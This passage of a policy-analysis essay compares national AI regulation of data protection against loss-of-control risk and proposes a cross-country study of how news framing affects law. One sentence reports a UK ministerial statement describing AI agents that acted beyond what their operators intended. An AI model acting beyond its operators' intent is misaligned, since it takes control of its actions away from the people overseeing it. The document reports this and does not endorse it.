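| Rivalry between states | Wide, especially in the United States and China | Weak for domestic agents, perhaps stricter for foreign ones |
| Lobbying | Wide, because a few rich developers bear the cost of rules on powerful models | Depends on whether businesses harmed by agents organise too |
| Harms that are easier to prove in court | Wide everywhere | In between, with more rules after each incident |

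Israel's reform fits the first explanation well, because the regulator existed before it had strong powers, and officials spent more than a decade trying to obtain them. Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT also came from an established authority. If the explanation holds, India should have a small gap, because it had no such authority until November 2025. It then set up a four-member board, according to *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and Notification of the DPDP Rules*, a summary by the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas. India does seem to have little binding law in force on either risk.

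Britain complicates this. It has had a public body for advanced AI since 2023, and IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* gives its mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances. Its tests now inform ministers. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a ministerial statement to Parliament in September 2026, cites the body's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The statement also describes agents that had acted beyond what their operators intended. A specialist body can evidently draw official attention to a risk, but it cannot enforce anything without legal powers.

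Legal tradition and trade explain some of the differences in privacy law. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that privacy is a fundamental right, which put pressure on the government to legislate. American federal law instead protects particular kinds of data, such as health records. Israel's amendments bring its law closer to EU standards, and the Library of Congress' *Israel* (2025) notes that the EU reaffirmed Israel's "adequacy" status in January 2024. That status lets companies send Europeans' personal data there without extra safeguards. Neither legal tradition nor the EU's trade rules gives a government a similar reason to regulate loss of control.

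California is evidence against the industry explanation, because the state regulates AI developers even though most of the leading American ones are based there. In Britain, ministers have given the opposite reason for caution, that the country depends on models from abroad. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, according to *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, by the law firm Bird & Bird. But the government's legislative programme of May 2026 did not include an AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*).

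On 6 December 2026, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out such a law on the BBC. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that a law that left Britain without access to the newest models "would be counterproductive". Reynolds added that the most advanced models come first from the United States and later from China, and that no country could solve the problem by legislating alone. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the interview followed a week of warnings from MI6 and the prime minister. British newspapers had the most anxious AI headlines in the five-country comparison, yet Britain still had no such law, which suggests that alarming news is not enough to produce one.

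Rivalry between countries could weaken both kinds of regulation. At a June 2026 hearing on a federal privacy bill, the Republican chair of the House committee said that the United States was competing with China to innovate, not with Europe to regulate (IANS, *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data*, 2026). That argument is at least as easy to make against safety tests. But American legislators are still drafting rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, and a House draft would suspend them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The three state laws that put the United States first in the ranking may therefore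 not last.

Lobbying is hard to observe. Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP* quotes the Democrat Frank Pallone accusing Republicans of overriding state consumer protections "at the behest of Big Tech". The political scientist Chinnu Parinandi describes better evidence in *Making AI policy*, a podcast interview (Grossmann, 2025). Parinandi and colleagues collected 181 AI bills from US states between 2018 and 2022 and identified which ones protected consumers. States were more likely to adopt AI laws under full Democratic control and less likely when inflation or unemployment rose. Parinandi thinks consumer groups drove the protective laws and large companies drove the ones meant to attract investment.

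The data end around ChatGPT's release, and Parinandi said legislators were treating AI as a fairly normal policy problem rather than a possible catastrophe. Still, party control is also consistent with the later laws, since Democrats hold the governorship and the legislature in California, New York and Illinois.

How easily a harm can be proved in court explains the general order in which harms are regulated better than it explains differences between countries, because a data leak has an identifiable victim everywhere. But legislators can change what must be proved. Israeli courts can now award up to 10,000 shekels (about $3,000) for some privacy violations without proof of harm. The American state laws on catastrophic risk work similarly, because a state can check, before anyone is hurt, whether a developer published a safety framework or reported an incident.

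These explanations overlap. An established authority, for example, probably also makes harms easier to prove. Together they account for several things that coverage cannot, including the age of privacy laws and Britain's reluctance to act alone. Not all of them point towards a focus on data protection. In *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026), a privacy expert says the federal privacy bill is unlikely to pass partly because Congress has competing priorities, such as catastrophic AI risk.

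### What framing might still do

The hypothesis may overstate the effect of news coverage. A frame could have no effect on how much a government regulates and still influence which remedies politicians feel able to propose, reject or defend. Allaham and colleagues argue that the media help set standards and expectations for holding AI developers accountable. On this view, news coverage affects which options seem legitimate, while institutions, industry and money determine which are adopted.

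*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey experiment in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, in which respondents chose between hypothetical packages of AI regulation. Respondents preferred safety over innovation more strongly if they saw AI as riskier, its effects as less predictable or themselves as more likely to be affected. If news makes people think AI is riskier, as some of the headline experiments suggest, it could therefore make strict rules more acceptable to voters. But the experiment did not vary how risky people thought AI was, so the link may exist because cautious people both fear AI and like regulation.

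The way ministers defend their decisions also fits. Reynolds said that the government understood the public demand for action but argued that a national law was the wrong tool, whereas President Trump dismissed the danger in September. Having to make that argument on a Sunday politics programme is a constraint that ministers in countries with little news about AI risk do not face. The British government also chose remedies that match a security frame. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced a package of measures. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the package included incident response and small changes to legislation.

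A weaker hypothesis is that a country's dominant frame predicts the kind of remedy its government chooses. Privacy-centred coverage would go with rights and fines, security coverage with defence agencies and incident teams, and opportunity-centred coverage with subsidies and bills that override stricter local rules. This is easier to believe than the original hypothesis, but nobody has tested it. Governments could also be shaping the coverage, since the Cabinet Office wrote the words "national defences" before reporters could repeat them. Suter and colleagues attribute the different frames in four legislatures to national and geopolitical priorities, which could also shape the news.

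### A study that could settle it

A better study would include more countries. With 30 instead of six, a rank correlation would need to be only about 0.36 to pass the same significance test. EU members share most of the relevant law, so researchers would have to count the EU once or compare how strictly its members enforce the rules.

In each country, researchers would transcribe the main evening bulletin of one public or state-run broadcaster and one commercial broadcaster every day for several years. Coders in each language would follow the same instructions and record how many minutes went to data protection, agentic risk and catastrophic risk, and whether anyone on air proposed a remedy. Every team would also code the same sample in translation, to check whether one team identified a particular frame more readily than the others.

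A second group, who had not seen the coverage data, would score regulation of each risk every month. Their score should count binding duties, enforcement cases and staff time, and should exclude the size of a country's AI industry. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) does this when comparing eight jurisdictions, giving governments no credit for more computing power or a larger AI workforce.

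Following the same countries over time would let researchers compare each country with itself:

regulation of a risk = country's usual level + that month's worldwide level + b × earlier coverage of the risk

The first term removes whatever stays the same in a country, such as its legal tradition. The second removes the effects of events that reach every country at once, such as the launch of a new model. The remaining variation can show whether a government does more than usual about a risk after its own broadcasters cover it more than usual.

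Even then, a domestic scandal could cause both the coverage and the law. Researchers therefore need changes in coverage that have nothing to do with policy, such as those caused by a crowded news day. The economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg used this idea in a 2007 study of American disaster relief and found that disasters during the Olympics or other big news events got less coverage and were less likely to receive aid.

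The same approach could work for AI incidents. Suppose, with invented figures, that incidents in quiet weeks get ten minutes of coverage and lead to official action within a year 26 per cent of the time, while similar incidents during a World Cup get four minutes and lead to action 20 per cent of the time. The World Cup doesn't affect how dangerous an incident is, so the six extra minutes of coverage appear to raise the chance of action by six percentage points, or one point a minute. An election would be a poor substitute for the World Cup because it keeps legislators away from their work as well as crowding out AI news.

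This method would need more than 1,500 incidents, about half of them in busy weeks, to reliably detect a difference between 20 and 26 per cent. No single country will have that many soon. Pooling data from 30 countries would help, but an incident reported in all of them would not count as 30 independent cases.

Crowded news days change how much coverage AI gets, but not which frame journalists use. Researchers could separate framing from agenda-setting by comparing the three risks. If extra minutes on leaked data were followed by more action on data protection and no change on loss of control, the choice of frame would matter. If extra minutes on any AI risk were followed by more action on all of them, the coverage would be making AI in general seem more important, and differences in framing would not explain why governments favour one risk.

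A more direct test would copy the American experiment in which 48 news outlets published stories on chosen subjects in randomly chosen weeks. Broadcasters could agree to run a planned report on privacy one week and one on AI agents another, in an order researchers pick at random. Independent newsrooms might refuse to let outsiders set their schedules, and state-run broadcasters would need the government's permission, which would invalidate the test.

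Either design would have to run for years, because lawmaking is slow. Israel took 17 years to get from the official report to the amendments. Researchers who counted only finished laws might find almost no change, so they would also need to record smaller steps, such as a regulator opening an inquiry, a ministry hiring AI specialists or a committee scheduling a hearing.
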